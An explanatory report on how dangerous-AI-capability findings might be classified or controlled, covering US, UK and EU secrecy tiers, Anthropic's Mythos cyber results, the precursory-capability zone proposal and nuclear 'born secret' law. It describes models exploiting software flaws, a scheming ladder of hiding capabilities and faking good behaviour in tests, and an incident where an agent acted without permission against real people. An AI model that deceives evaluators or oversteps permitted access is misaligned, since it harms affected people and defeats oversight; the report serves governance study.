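# Protecting Information About Dangerous AI Capabilities: Classification, Controlled Markings and Security in Proportion to Risk

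## What AI capability information is and how secrecy systems work

Capability information is anything that reveals what an AI model can do or how to get the model to do it, from a test score to a working attack. AI companies and governments produce a great deal of it because they test new models for dangerous skills before release. Someone must then decide who may see the results, in how much detail, and how long to restrict them. Governments have long made the same decisions about weapons, codes and intelligence, and the classification systems they built are an obvious template for AI. How well those systems fit depends on which information needs protecting and from whom.

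One test shows how many kinds of AI capability information there are. On 7 April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, described an unreleased model built by their employer, the US AI company Anthropic. When a user told it to, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and an attacker could have used it to crash machines remotely. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to produce an attack overnight and had a complete, working one by morning. The company held back a general release and gave the model to selected software makers and maintainers through Project Glasswing, a programme to which it committed $100 million in usage credits.

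### The kinds of capability information

The simplest piece of capability information is the fact that a model can do this. An attacker learns from it that the attempt is worth making, and a rival developer learns that the goal is within reach. Carlini and colleagues also explained that nobody had trained the model specifically for hacking, and that the skill came with general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. That explanation is also capability information, and is arguably more useful to a rival than the fact itself, since it implies that any developer who keeps improving a general model will reach the same capability.

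Scores also show which model is more capable and by how much. The team had models try to turn flaws in the Firefox browser, all since patched, into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Those numbers would help a thief decide which model to steal and give a competing developer a target, though they would not help anyone break into a computer.

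Once test questions are public, they may end up in the training data of later models, which can then answer from memory, so the score no longer measures skill. The Anthropic team used undiscovered flaws partly for this reason, since a model cannot have memorised a bug that nobody has found. In biology or chemistry, the questions and answers may also contain hazardous detail. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, provides for a classified benchmarking process for cyber capabilities.

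Another kind of capability information is the method testers used to draw the capability out, which they call elicitation. It can involve prompts, software tools, extra training or removing a model's tendency to refuse requests. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international group of AI scientists, treated some work on testing for dangerous capabilities as a shared interest but cautioned that methods for eliciting more dangerous ones "could be sensitive to share". Anthropic published almost all of its method for finding software vulnerabilities. The testers put a program and its source code in an isolated container and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The model first rated the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs. Separate copies then worked through the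 files, starting with the highest rated, and a final copy checked each report. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000. A method this simple is of little use to outsiders who lack the model, but it becomes much more valuable to an attacker once a comparable model goes on sale.

The flaws themselves are far more dangerous to disclose, because anyone with the details can exploit them without AI. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's testers were most alarmed by the model's ability to go beyond single flaws and assemble complete chains of attack. When the company announced its results, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so it withheld them. It instead published hashes, short fingerprints computed from the hidden reports, which it can later use to prove what it had found and when. It promised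 to release each report within 135 days of telling the people responsible for the software about the flaw. Such details need little protection once users have installed the patch.

A model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, have no such end. Anyone who copies them gets every capability at once, including those no tester has found yet, and can train the model to stop refusing requests. Knowledge of the training techniques takes longer to exploit, because a rival would still need the computing power to build an equivalent model, but the rival would not have to steal the weights.

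Anthropic published the fact that the capability existed, the scores and the method, but withheld the unpatched flaws and the weights. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company also issued a 244-page model card (a document of test results and safety findings), its first for a model it was not selling.

### Two fears, and the case for telling people

Those who want capability information kept secret usually fear that it will spread to hostile actors or speed up a race between developers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) raise both fears in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a study of what outside testers should be allowed to see. They warn that disclosure could expose design and training choices "that competitors could steal or adversaries could exploit". They add that testers who are allowed to retrain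 a model and probe its safety filters will learn how to get round those filters, and that this knowledge would help an attacker if it leaked.

The two fears require different protection. Against a criminal group or a hostile state, it makes sense to guard the flaw, the bypass and the weights, while the bare fact that the capability exists matters much less. But that fact alone can drive a race, because one impressive score may persuade a rival to hurry and cut its testing short. Preventing this through secrecy means hiding what the public has most reason to know. The evidence that disclosure causes racing is also weaker than the evidence for theft and misuse, which leave traces. A company's decision to speed up has many causes, and developers who cannot see each other's results may assume the worst and race anyway.

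Defenders need to know which capabilities are coming, and the maintainers of a flawed program need the details of the flaw. Governments need enough information to make rules. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) argued that officials who lack information about capabilities will regulate too much or too little, and found that companies often shared it only when they deployed a model. Researchers need to check claims about capabilities. Charnock and colleagues expect that outside testers with more access would miss fewer dangerous capabilities and exaggerate fewer. The need is pressing because the science of evaluating capabilities is not fully mature, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which suggested that improving it could be critical within several months. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that withholding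 information made some of their own claims difficult to verify.

Pistillo and Stix, of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, proposed that companies report early to government AI institutes about AI capabilities. The institutes would protect this information more tightly as a capability neared a danger threshold, and classify it if necessary.

### How classification works in the United States

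Classification is a government's formal decision that disclosing certain information would damage national security. Only people with a security clearance may then see that information. In the United States, the president sets almost all the rules. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which a statute makes secret from the moment it is created, whoever produces it. All other classified information falls under *Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama signed on 29 December 2009.

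That order has outlasted several attempts at reform. National Security Council staff began an overhaul in June 2022, but the talks produced no new policies, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). The office, part of the National Archives, supervises the whole system. It was still applying the order on 30 March 2026, when its *ISOO Notice 2026-01* (2026) barred officials from entering classified information into internet-connected AI systems. No public record shows that the order had been replaced by early December 2026.

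Information becomes classified only if four conditions hold together:

1. The person deciding has "original classification authority". The president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials whom the president designates have it, and they can delegate it in writing.
2. The US government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it or controls it.
3. The information belongs to one of eight categories. These include cryptology, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure, and weapons of mass destruction.
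4. The official determines that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The expected damage also determines the classification level. Information is Confidential if the expected harm is "damage", Secret if it is "serious damage", and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave damage". An official who has significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified, and one who is unsure between two levels must choose the lower. Neither rule is enforceable in court.

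The results of a serious AI cyber test would fit the categories and pass the damage test fairly easily. The second condition is harder to meet, because it requires a prior connection to the government. Anthropic found its flaws with its own model, staff and money, so no official could have classified the report under this order merely by judging it dangerous. The government can create the connection by running the test itself, which makes the questions and results its own even if the model is not, or by paying a company to run one. Contractors, licensees and grantees who produce something they believe should be classified must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. Controlled Unclassified Information, the lesser marking for sensitive material that is not classified, depends on a similar link to government.

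The order also limits classification by subject and motive. Officials may not classify "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security". A theorem about how neural networks learn would probably be exempt, but a study of how well a model attacks power grids would not, because it is neither basic nor remote from security. Nor may officials classify information to hide a violation of law, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition. Officials who fear a race therefore could not properly classify a test score just to slow one company's commercial rivals, and would have to show how a faster race damages the nation. Officials may, however, classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that none reveals alone, so a table of many harmless-looking scores might qualify.

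In fiscal year 2024, nineteen agencies reported only 1,661 officials who could make original classification decisions. Their decisions go into classification guides. Everyone else with access practices derivative classification, which means following the guides or copying the markings from source documents. Suppose an official decides that the success rates of AI models against a certain military network are Secret. An analyst who later quotes one of those rates in a briefing must mark that passage Secret too, without reassessing the danger. If the briefing draws on several sources, it stays classified for the longest period that applies to any of them. Each document carries its level, the name or identifier of the classifier, the reason for classification and a date for release, and each portion has its own marking. *Information Security Marking Metadata*, a technical standard from the Office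 of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), puts these markings in machine-readable form so that software can control who opens each file.

To see classified information, a person needs a clearance, which is an agency's finding that he or she is eligible for access. The person must also sign a non-disclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning that he or she requires the particular information for an authorised government task. A Top Secret clearance therefore does not entitle a submarine specialist to browse AI test results. A few senior officials, including the secretaries of defence and energy and the director of national intelligence, can also create a special access programme, which imposes tighter rules on one body of information than its classification level would normally require. To create one, the official must find that the threat to the information is exceptional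 and that the ordinary criteria for access are not enough.

These rules suit a weapons laboratory better than software. A volunteer who maintains a widely used open-source program is unlikely to have a security clearance and may not be American. If an agency classified information about a flaw in that program, it could not tell the person best placed to fix it unless it wrote a version for uncleared readers, which intelligence agencies call a tearline. Under the order, classifiers should prepare such versions whenever practicable.

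An official who first classifies information must set a date or event that will end the secrecy. If the official cannot determine an earlier date or event, the default is 10 years, which can be extended to 25. For a software flaw, the event could be the release of a patch, since the flaw might become public that day, and 10 years would be far too long. Records of permanent historical value are declassified automatically at the end of their 25th year, but agencies can seek exemptions for information such as intelligence sources, current vulnerabilities and anything that would help with weapons of mass destruction. The most sensitive records can stay secret for more than 50 years. Anyone may request an earlier review. Leaked information legally remains classified.

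The executive can also declassify secrets early. *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in July that President Trump had given Bill Pulte, a senior official, the freedom to do this. It quoted a former official who worried about the exposure of cyber exploits, among other things. A company that gives its findings to the government relies on the restraint of whoever holds this power.

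### The British and European tiers

The United Kingdom has used three tiers since 2014. The Council of the European Union set out four in its security rules of 2013.

| System | Tiers, lowest first | What decides the tier |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Confidential, Secret, Top Secret | Damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security |
| United Kingdom | Official, Secret, Top Secret | Sensitivity and the ability of likely attackers; Official covers routine government work |
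| European Union | Restricted, Confidential, Secret, Top Secret | Disadvantage, harm, serious harm or exceptionally grave prejudice to the interests of the EU or its members |

All British government information is at least Official, so a civil servant who receives an AI test result chooses a tier without first deciding, as an American official would, whether to classify it. The EU's Restricted tier, which sits below Confidential, requires only that disclosure could be disadvantageous, and no American classified level is equivalent to it.

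### How much the United States over-classifies

Critics have complained for decades that American officials classify too much information. Congress responded in 2010 with the Reducing Over-Classification Act, which the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* lists among the main developments of that period. Nobody knows how large the problem is today. In September 2026, Lauren Harper pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* that the last government-wide counts are for 2017. Officials made 58,501 original classification decisions that year and 49 million derivative ones. That is more than 800 derivative decisions for each original one, which helps to explain how one over-cautious entry in a classification guide can spread. The oversight office stopped publishing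 the counts because the agencies' data were so poor.

Inspections give a partial view. In fiscal year 2024, the Information Security Oversight Office examined 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34% of them. The most common error was a missing list of sources, and others included wrong durations and wrong names in the "classified by" line. Such figures are therefore not a rate of over-classification, though people sometimes cite them as one. The classification guides are more worrying, because derivative classifiers depend on them. The office reviewed nine guides and found eight deficient in some respect. At one agency, none of the employees interviewed used the guide or knew it existed, and the four officials with original classification authority had not made a decision in nearly 15 years.

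The costs are also unclear. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on security clearance investigations in 2021, about $714 million in 2022, roughly $300 million in 2023 and just over $983 million in 2024, and the oversight office could not tell whether spending had changed that much or agencies had changed how they counted it. *Secrecy Conceals Some Classification Costs* (Aftergood, 2009) put the total cost of protecting classified information in government and industry at $9.85 billion for 2008. The following year's estimate left out the CIA and the large Pentagon intelligence agencies because their costs are themselves classified (Federation of American Scientists, 2010).

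Classification has drawbacks besides the money it costs. Members of the Public Interest Declassification Board, a federal advisory body, held a public discussion in November 2025 on how over-classification slows the sharing of intelligence, according to the board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026). The board is also still pressing for the release of a 7,000-word summary of intelligence reporting before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and seventeen interview transcripts, all from the official inquiry into the attacks. The inquiry wanted these records made public, but they remain secret more than two decades later. Some would now apply the same system to findings about AI models that are out of date within a year.

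## The proposal to raise protection as a capability nears a danger threshold

Pistillo and Stix wanted governments to hear about a dangerous capability while models were still approaching it, and they accepted that these early reports would need more protection as the danger grew. Their paper, posted in November 2024 and revised that December, built on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies had signed at a summit in Seoul earlier that year. The companies agreed to share details too sensitive for the public with "trusted actors" such as their home governments, but the commitments did not specify which details or when. Most reporting came at a model's release or later. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published its safety results in August.

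### Precursory capabilities and zones

The idea comes from nuclear safety, where engineers draw event trees to trace the steps that lead to an accident. Pistillo and Stix instead traced the skills that lead to a dangerous capability. A precursory capability is a simpler skill that a model must have before it can have a more dangerous one, so they call it a "but for" skill. In their example, a thief who wants to empty a vault must be able to pick locks, which takes knowledge of lock mechanisms and precision with tools. Before that, the thief must be able to hold the tools and see or feel the vault.

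A zone is a band of these skills, defined by how close they are to a red line, a level of capability whose risk would be unacceptable without adequate safeguards. The paper works through only one example, scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the lightest zone, the model can reason about itself and achieve goals. Further along, it can reason that people have power over it and that its goals differ from theirs. Next, it can hide what it can do and fake good behaviour in tests, first under weak oversight and then under strong. At the far end, it can game its evaluations without anyone noticing.

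AI companies already had their own capability thresholds, but these differed between companies and were not necessarily steps that depended on one another. Pistillo and Stix wanted the companies to agree on a single set.

### What companies would report, and to whom

A company would report a precursory capability as soon as it found one in its own tests, before releasing the model. Other industries already disclose performance this early. For example, an applicant for an American nuclear licence must state the plant's maximum power.

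The reports would go to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Their staff understand the tests, and the institutes do not compete with the companies, which should ease the fear that reports will intensify a race. Most are not regulators, so a company can admit a problem without giving evidence to a body that could fine it. The EU AI Office is an exception, since it can investigate companies and order corrective measures. For that case, Pistillo and Stix suggested separating the staff who receive reports from the staff who enforce the law, or adopting a leniency scheme like the one in EU cartel law, where the first company to come forward with sufficient evidence escapes the fine. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a similar plan from the think tank IAPS, would have a central coordinator receive evidence of capabilities that could be used for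 attack or defence.

### Protection in proportion to the zone

Under the third recommendation, an institute would handle each report according to the zone of the capability it describes, with a "controlled" marking or classification for the more sensitive reports if necessary. In the scheming example, the finding that a model can reason about other people affecting it would get less protection than the finding that it can fake good behaviour. Pistillo and Stix set the American, British and European tiers side by side but did not assign a marking to each zone, and they cautioned that the tiers did not strictly match the zones. They thought the UK institute was probably already treating company information as Official, the lowest British tier, with the labels "sensitive" and "commercial".

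As the reports became more sensitive, an institute could also require selected company employees to obtain security clearances, and then exchange information only with them. The company already knows its own results, so the clearances would mainly protect what the institute sends back, such as the institute's analysis or a comparison with a rival's model. A special access programme could further limit who may read about each topic. These restrictions would be a drawback for a company whose best testers are foreign citizens, because they cannot normally hold American clearances.

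These records also need protection from freedom-of-information requests. Anyone can ask a government agency for its records, and a journalist or competitor might well ask for these. American law exempts classified information, and British law allows an exemption to safeguard national security. A report marked only as controlled would not fall under the American exemption that Pistillo and Stix cite and would have to qualify for a different one.

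Their legal argument for classification is incomplete. They point out that the American order covers the capabilities and vulnerabilities of systems relating to national security, and conclude that if the fears about misuse and racing are correct, the information "may well be classified or at least controlled". This covers the subject and the harm, but the order also requires a prior link to the government. An institute that receives a company's test results can restrict its own copy and analysis, but the company keeps the original and can still publish it unless it has agreed not to. In the United States, the scheme would therefore depend more on contracts and consent than on the power to classify.

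### Sharing between countries

A model built in one country can do harm in another, so the fourth recommendation is that institutes warn each other when a model reaches a precursory capability. An institute would send a warning only if the receiving institute could guarantee adequate security. Pistillo and Stix proposed using three existing tools for this.

The EU already has agreements on classified information with the United Kingdom and the United States. Each side must protect the other's secrets at least as well as its own, keep them in secure facilities and show them only to cleared people. Under the EU–UK agreement, neither side may pass them on without written approval. The agreements also match each side's classification levels to the other's. Reports that are sensitive but unclassified would need some other arrangement. The British and American AI safety institutes signed a memorandum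 of understanding in 2024, and the British institute shared its test results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet under it.

American officials also write "REL TO" on a document, followed by the countries or organisations that may receive it. "REL TO FVEY" releases it to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Pistillo and Stix imagined a "REL TO AISI" marking for cleared staff with a need to know at any AI safety institute. But the institutes are not an alliance, and the paper's list of institutes and similar bodies includes ones in Britain, Japan, Kenya and China. A marking that covered all of them would be too broad for anything secret, and excluding the countries that officials did not trust would reduce it to an ordinary list of allies.

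Tearlines, the versions of a report written for readers without clearance, look more useful. The full report might name the model, the company and the software the model broke into. The tearline might say only that a model in development can now attack current web browsers and that governments should install updates faster than usual. Recipients could act on that information, and it would be of little help to a thief or a rival.

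### What the follow-up changed

On 6 February 2025 Apollo Research published a summary of its thinking, *Precursory Capabilities*. It kept the recommendations on reporting and protection and added a second use for precursory capabilities, as tripwires for companies' safety commitments, which Pistillo (2025) argued for in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*. A company whose model showed a listed capability would have to take safety measures it had chosen in advance. Ideally it would also stop developing or deploying the model until it could make a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

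The follow-up also called for a common standard. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would first draft the list of skills, and bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the US National Institute of Standards and Technology would then agree on a final version. Pistillo acknowledged that an ISO standard usually takes about three years and that experts might never agree, and suggested starting with the parts they already agree on.

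Combining the two uses creates a conflict that neither paper resolves. The tripwires were meant partly to let outsiders verify that companies were keeping their commitments. But if the finding that triggers a commitment is classified, only outsiders with clearance can check it. Checking would then be hardest in the zones nearest the red line, where it matters most. Apollo Research's *An Overview Of Our Current Governance Efforts* later listed the zoning paper among the research behind Apollo's input to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and to several American bills.

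### An invented example: four zones of cyber skill

The ladder below is a made-up example. Its red line is a model that can break into a well-defended network and take it over without human help.

| Zone | What the model can do | Marking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read a program's source code and explain a published flaw | None |
| 2 | Find a flaw that nobody knew about | Controlled Unclassified Information |
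| 3 | Turn a single flaw into a working attack | Secret |
| 4 | Combine several flaws to take control of an up-to-date machine | Top Secret |

Suppose a US government institute tests a model and finds that it has reached zone 3. Because the institute ran the test, the government can lawfully classify the results. They include a score (the model built a working attack in 60 of 100 attempts), the method used to get this performance, and an unpatched flaw in a popular web browser and the attack that exploits it. All three are Secret under the ladder.

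That is probably too much protection for the score, since nobody can attack a browser with it and legislators and customers have good reason to want it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, included results from several such tests, although the company gave only vetted users direct access to the model. Secrecy would also not protect such a score for long. Britain's AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, did about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

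A confidentiality agreement with named testers, reviewed every few months, would suit the method better than a Secret marking. The method becomes more dangerous as comparable open-weight models appear, whereas classification is designed for information that becomes less sensitive with age. Outside testers also need the method to check the score, and many of them have no clearance.

Information about the flaw needs tight control, but only for a short time. A Secret marking would keep it from a maintainer without a clearance during the weeks when the flaw could do the most harm, and might stay in force long after a patch had made the information nearly worthless.

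### Where the argument is weak

Under the scheme, someone has to order the zones before the dangerous capability exists. In the invented ladder, zone 2 is not a true precondition for zone 3, because a model can turn a published flaw into an attack without ever having found a new one. The red line requires both skills, but neither requires the other. Pistillo and Stix anticipated such cases and recommended that later versions show precursory capabilities as a network of causal links. But classification levels form a single ranking, so an official would still have to decide which of two unrelated skills to classify higher.

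Having a "but for" skill is also weaker evidence that a model is near a dangerous capability than the word "zone" implies. A model cannot have the capability without the skill, but a model with the skill may be close to the capability or nowhere near it. Harmless work can require the same skill, just as dentistry and breaking into vaults both require good hand-eye coordination.

Apollo tested the approach on its own work, with poor results. In May 2024 it had designed tests for two supposed precursors of scheming: reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what others know. It published tests of scheming itself that December. Apollo Research's *Research Note* (2025) describes running both sets on 22 models, 100 times per test, to check whether the precursor scores would have given warning of the scheming scores. The precursor scores explained little of the variation in scheming scores.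 Some combinations of thresholds missed few models, but often only because they were almost trivially true. The easy versions of the precursor tests had some value, but the hard versions were useless or misleading. In one task, the model had to write an email containing a word that a filter kept blocking. The easy version told the model about the filter. The hard version gave no hint, so even very capable models often failed to notice the problem and scored zero. Apollo judged the reliability "clearly insufficient" for high-stakes use and recommended testing for the dangerous capability directly wherever possible.

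This exercise is limited evidence against the zones. It was small, Apollo itself considered the tests flawed, and the scheming tests measured a model's willingness to scheme as well as its ability. Cyber skills are easier to test, because an attack either works or fails. Better tests might well restore some of the early warning. Until someone builds them, an institute that marked reports by zone would sometimes give a low marking to a report on a model that was already dangerous.

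Capabilities may also rise too fast for the markings to keep up. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Claude Opus 4.6 rarely produced a working attack, while Mythos Preview, which the company announced two months later, often did and could also assemble complete chains of attack. On the invented ladder, that is a move from the bottom of zone 3 into zone 4 between one model and the next. But the company may see a steady climb where outsiders see a jump, because it can test a model repeatedly during training. A test that counts only complete successes also makes progress look more sudden than it is, because an attack that almost works scores nothing. The markings could therefore keep up if companies test often and report to the institute at once, as Pistillo and Stix asked, but not if the institute hears only about finished models.

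The three items in zone 3 show that a capability's nearness to a red line is a poor measure of the harm from disclosing information about it. A low-zone report may contain a flaw that would let criminals into a million computers, while the company may have already announced a high-zone score. Pistillo and Stix can reply that they never meant one marking to cover everything, since their tearlines separate the warning from the details and American rules already require a separate marking for each portion of a classified document. But once officials mark each item according to who could misuse it, who needs it and for how long, the zone no longer determines the protection. Officials could still use the zone to decide how quickly a company must report and how senior the official reading the report should be. British policy, which the paper cites, sets security by the consequences of a leak and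 by the abilities and motives of likely attackers, neither of which depends on a model's distance from a threshold.

A marking may also reveal what it protects. If a published ladder equates Secret with zone 3, anyone who learns that the report on a certain model is Secret also learns roughly what the model can do, even if the report never leaks. A refused freedom-of-information request or a sudden round of security clearances at one company would be a strong hint, and merely knowing that a new capability exists might start a race. To prevent this, an agency can refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists if its existence is itself classified. Officials could keep the ladder secret, but companies could then hardly adopt it as their common standard. Or officials could handle every report at the same high level, so that nobody could infer a model's capabilities from its marking. That would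 work, but it would abandon the principle of protection in proportion to risk, because trivial results would be guarded as closely as grave ones.

### What became of the intended recipients

The American side of the plan changed almost at once. Pistillo noted in January 2025 that President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order directing developers to report safety-test results to the government. The US AI Safety Institute later became CAISI, which has since stopped publishing. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

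Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, kept testing models before release until the late summer of 2026. A warning came in June, when the Trump administration temporarily but effectively barred anyone who was not a US national from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access beforehand, the first time it had done so, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. But METR (2026), an American nonprofit, had ten business days with the model before its release, and Anthropic also gave it scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a member of staff.

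The explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, identified the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and reported that a British official had confirmed it. A senior American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

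On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, though by then the institute had missed the launch of Mythos 5.1.

Pistillo and Stix had expected the reluctance to come from companies, and they called the institutes neutral because the institutes don't compete with companies. But each institute belongs to a government, and governments compete even with close allies. None of the tools for sharing abroad would have helped Britain in September, because they all apply only after a government has decided to share. The stated reason for the delay also had nothing to do with how well the British institute keeps secrets, which was the condition the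 paper had set.

That condition is hard to meet, however. On 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a cyber test. The institute had run one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* disclosed a week later that in 10 of those runs, an AI agent had acted without permission against real people and organisations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. A company deciding what to entrust to the institute would reasonably ask how well it contains models under test as well as how well it protects company reports, though a failure at one is not the same as a failure at the other.

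The British institute also has no legal power to demand a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that giving it that power would take legislation. Pistillo and Stix had counted the lack of regulatory powers as an advantage, because companies would speak more freely to a body that could not punish them. But in September 2026 it also meant that the institute could not require a company to provide a model.

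## Nuclear weapons information that is secret from its creation

Nuclear weapons information is the main exception to the American rule that officials cannot classify a purely private discovery. A physicist who works out a new bomb design at home has produced a government secret and may not share it with anyone who lacks a security clearance. The law that makes such designs secret already limits how AI companies test their models, and some researchers have examined whether Congress could pass a similar law for AI research.

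### How physicists came to censor themselves

Nuclear secrecy began with scientists, before any government asked for it. In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium nucleus. Experiments early the next year indicated that each split released two or three neutrons, which made a chain reaction, and therefore a bomb, conceivable. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist at Columbia University in New York, feared that Nazi Germany would build such a bomb. From February 1939 he urged colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to stop publishing on fission.

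The scientists' main worry was losing credit for their discoveries. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* (Quist, 2002) describes their proposal that authors submit papers as usual, so that the date established who was first, but ask the journal to delay publication. Anthropic's hashes of unpublished software flaws similarly establish a date without revealing the details. The journal editors agreed to the plan, but the organisers failed to bring in Frédéric Joliot, who led the French research, and some American scientists saw no need for secrecy, so the plan lapsed.

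The US government showed little interest. In April 1940 an admiral observing its uranium committee suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary. Szilard had already withheld a paper in February, and others followed. The most important of these papers reported how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Some reactors need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. The measurement showed that graphite, a form of carbon, would be an excellent moderator, and the Americans used it successfully. German scientists made similar measurements but got them wrong, so they rejected graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained enough of for their key experiments.

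The graphite paper is strong evidence that withholding a scientific result can hinder a weapons programme, but the success of withholding it depended on luck. The Germans had made a mistake that the American paper would have exposed, and a more careful German measurement would also have revealed it. Quist claims only that the German effort "might have been significantly different" with the American results.

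The self-censorship also failed to keep some information from getting out. The Princeton physicist L. A. Turner withheld a paper on making plutonium in a reactor. Shortly afterwards, the journal *Physical Review* printed a report from Berkeley on the discovery of neptunium. The report contained a clue to the same route, and Britain protested through its embassy. In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to review fission papers before publication. It would circulate sensitive papers to a few researchers and let the journals print them later with their original dates. But a Soviet physicist noticed that American journals now carried few articles on the atomic nucleus, and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret.

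### The Atomic Energy Acts

The US Army took over the bomb project in 1942 and imposed a far stricter system of secrecy. After the war, Congress had to decide how much of that secrecy to keep. The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act, introduced in December 1945, would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. Legislators found the two very hard to separate. One witness told them that basic knowledge and practical know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion". News of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada broke early in 1946. The Act that became law on 1 August 1946 controlled nearly all atomic information.

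Congress called this information Restricted Data. The replacement Act of 1954 defines it as all data concerning any of three subjects:

1. the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
2. the production of special nuclear material, which mainly means plutonium and enriched uranium;
3. the use of that material to produce energy.

Data stays in the category until the government removes it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified" because it falls under the Act as soon as someone produces it.

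| | Ordinary classified information | Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The president's executive order | An act of Congress |
| What makes it secret | An official's decision | Its subject |
| Information from private sources | Only with a link to the government | Covered, whoever produces it |
| Judgement about harm | Before the secrecy starts | When someone considers ending it |

The last row matters most in practice. Restricted Data is secret without any finding that disclosure would do damage, and officials weigh the danger only when they consider releasing the information. The 1946 Act allowed release if publication would not adversely affect "the common defense and security". The 1954 Act requires only that publication pose no "undue risk", a looser test that Congress adopted partly so that industry could build nuclear power stations.

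Someone must still decide whether a new piece of information fits the definition. Since 1998, only the energy secretary or the deputy secretary have been able to make that decision for privately produced information, and they must do so personally and in writing. The first such decision, on 26 June 2001, covered a method of enriching uranium with lasers.

Enrichment research also follows a more gradual rule. Scientists can work openly on methods other than the two established ones, gaseous diffusion and the gas centrifuge, until a method shows "reasonable potential" to produce practical quantities of weapons material. The work must be classified only at that point, which Quist calls its "adolescence". This is the closest nuclear counterpart to Pistillo and Stix's idea of raising protection as a capability approaches a threshold. But the enrichment threshold is based on the technology's own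 performance, whereas their zones depend on simpler skills that may be poor predictors of the capability. Under the gradual rule, work published before the threshold may also help someone else reach it.

The name Formerly Restricted Data is misleading, because this information is still classified. The 1954 Act lets the nuclear and defence authorities jointly move information from Restricted Data into this category if it relates mainly to the military use of weapons. Military personnel can then see it with their ordinary clearances. Formerly Restricted Data also came to include sensitive design details, such as how weapons are armed and fuzed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as "Restricted Data"*. The law did not allow such details to be moved back to Restricted Data, so in August 2011 the energy secretary, Steven Chu, asked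 Congress for the power to do so.

For three decades the government enforced the Acts against private parties mostly by asking them to comply. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then in charge, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies already printed. In the 1960s four companies stopped private research on gas centrifuges at the commission's request. Because everyone complied, no court had to decide whether the government could have forced them to.

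### United States v. The Progressive

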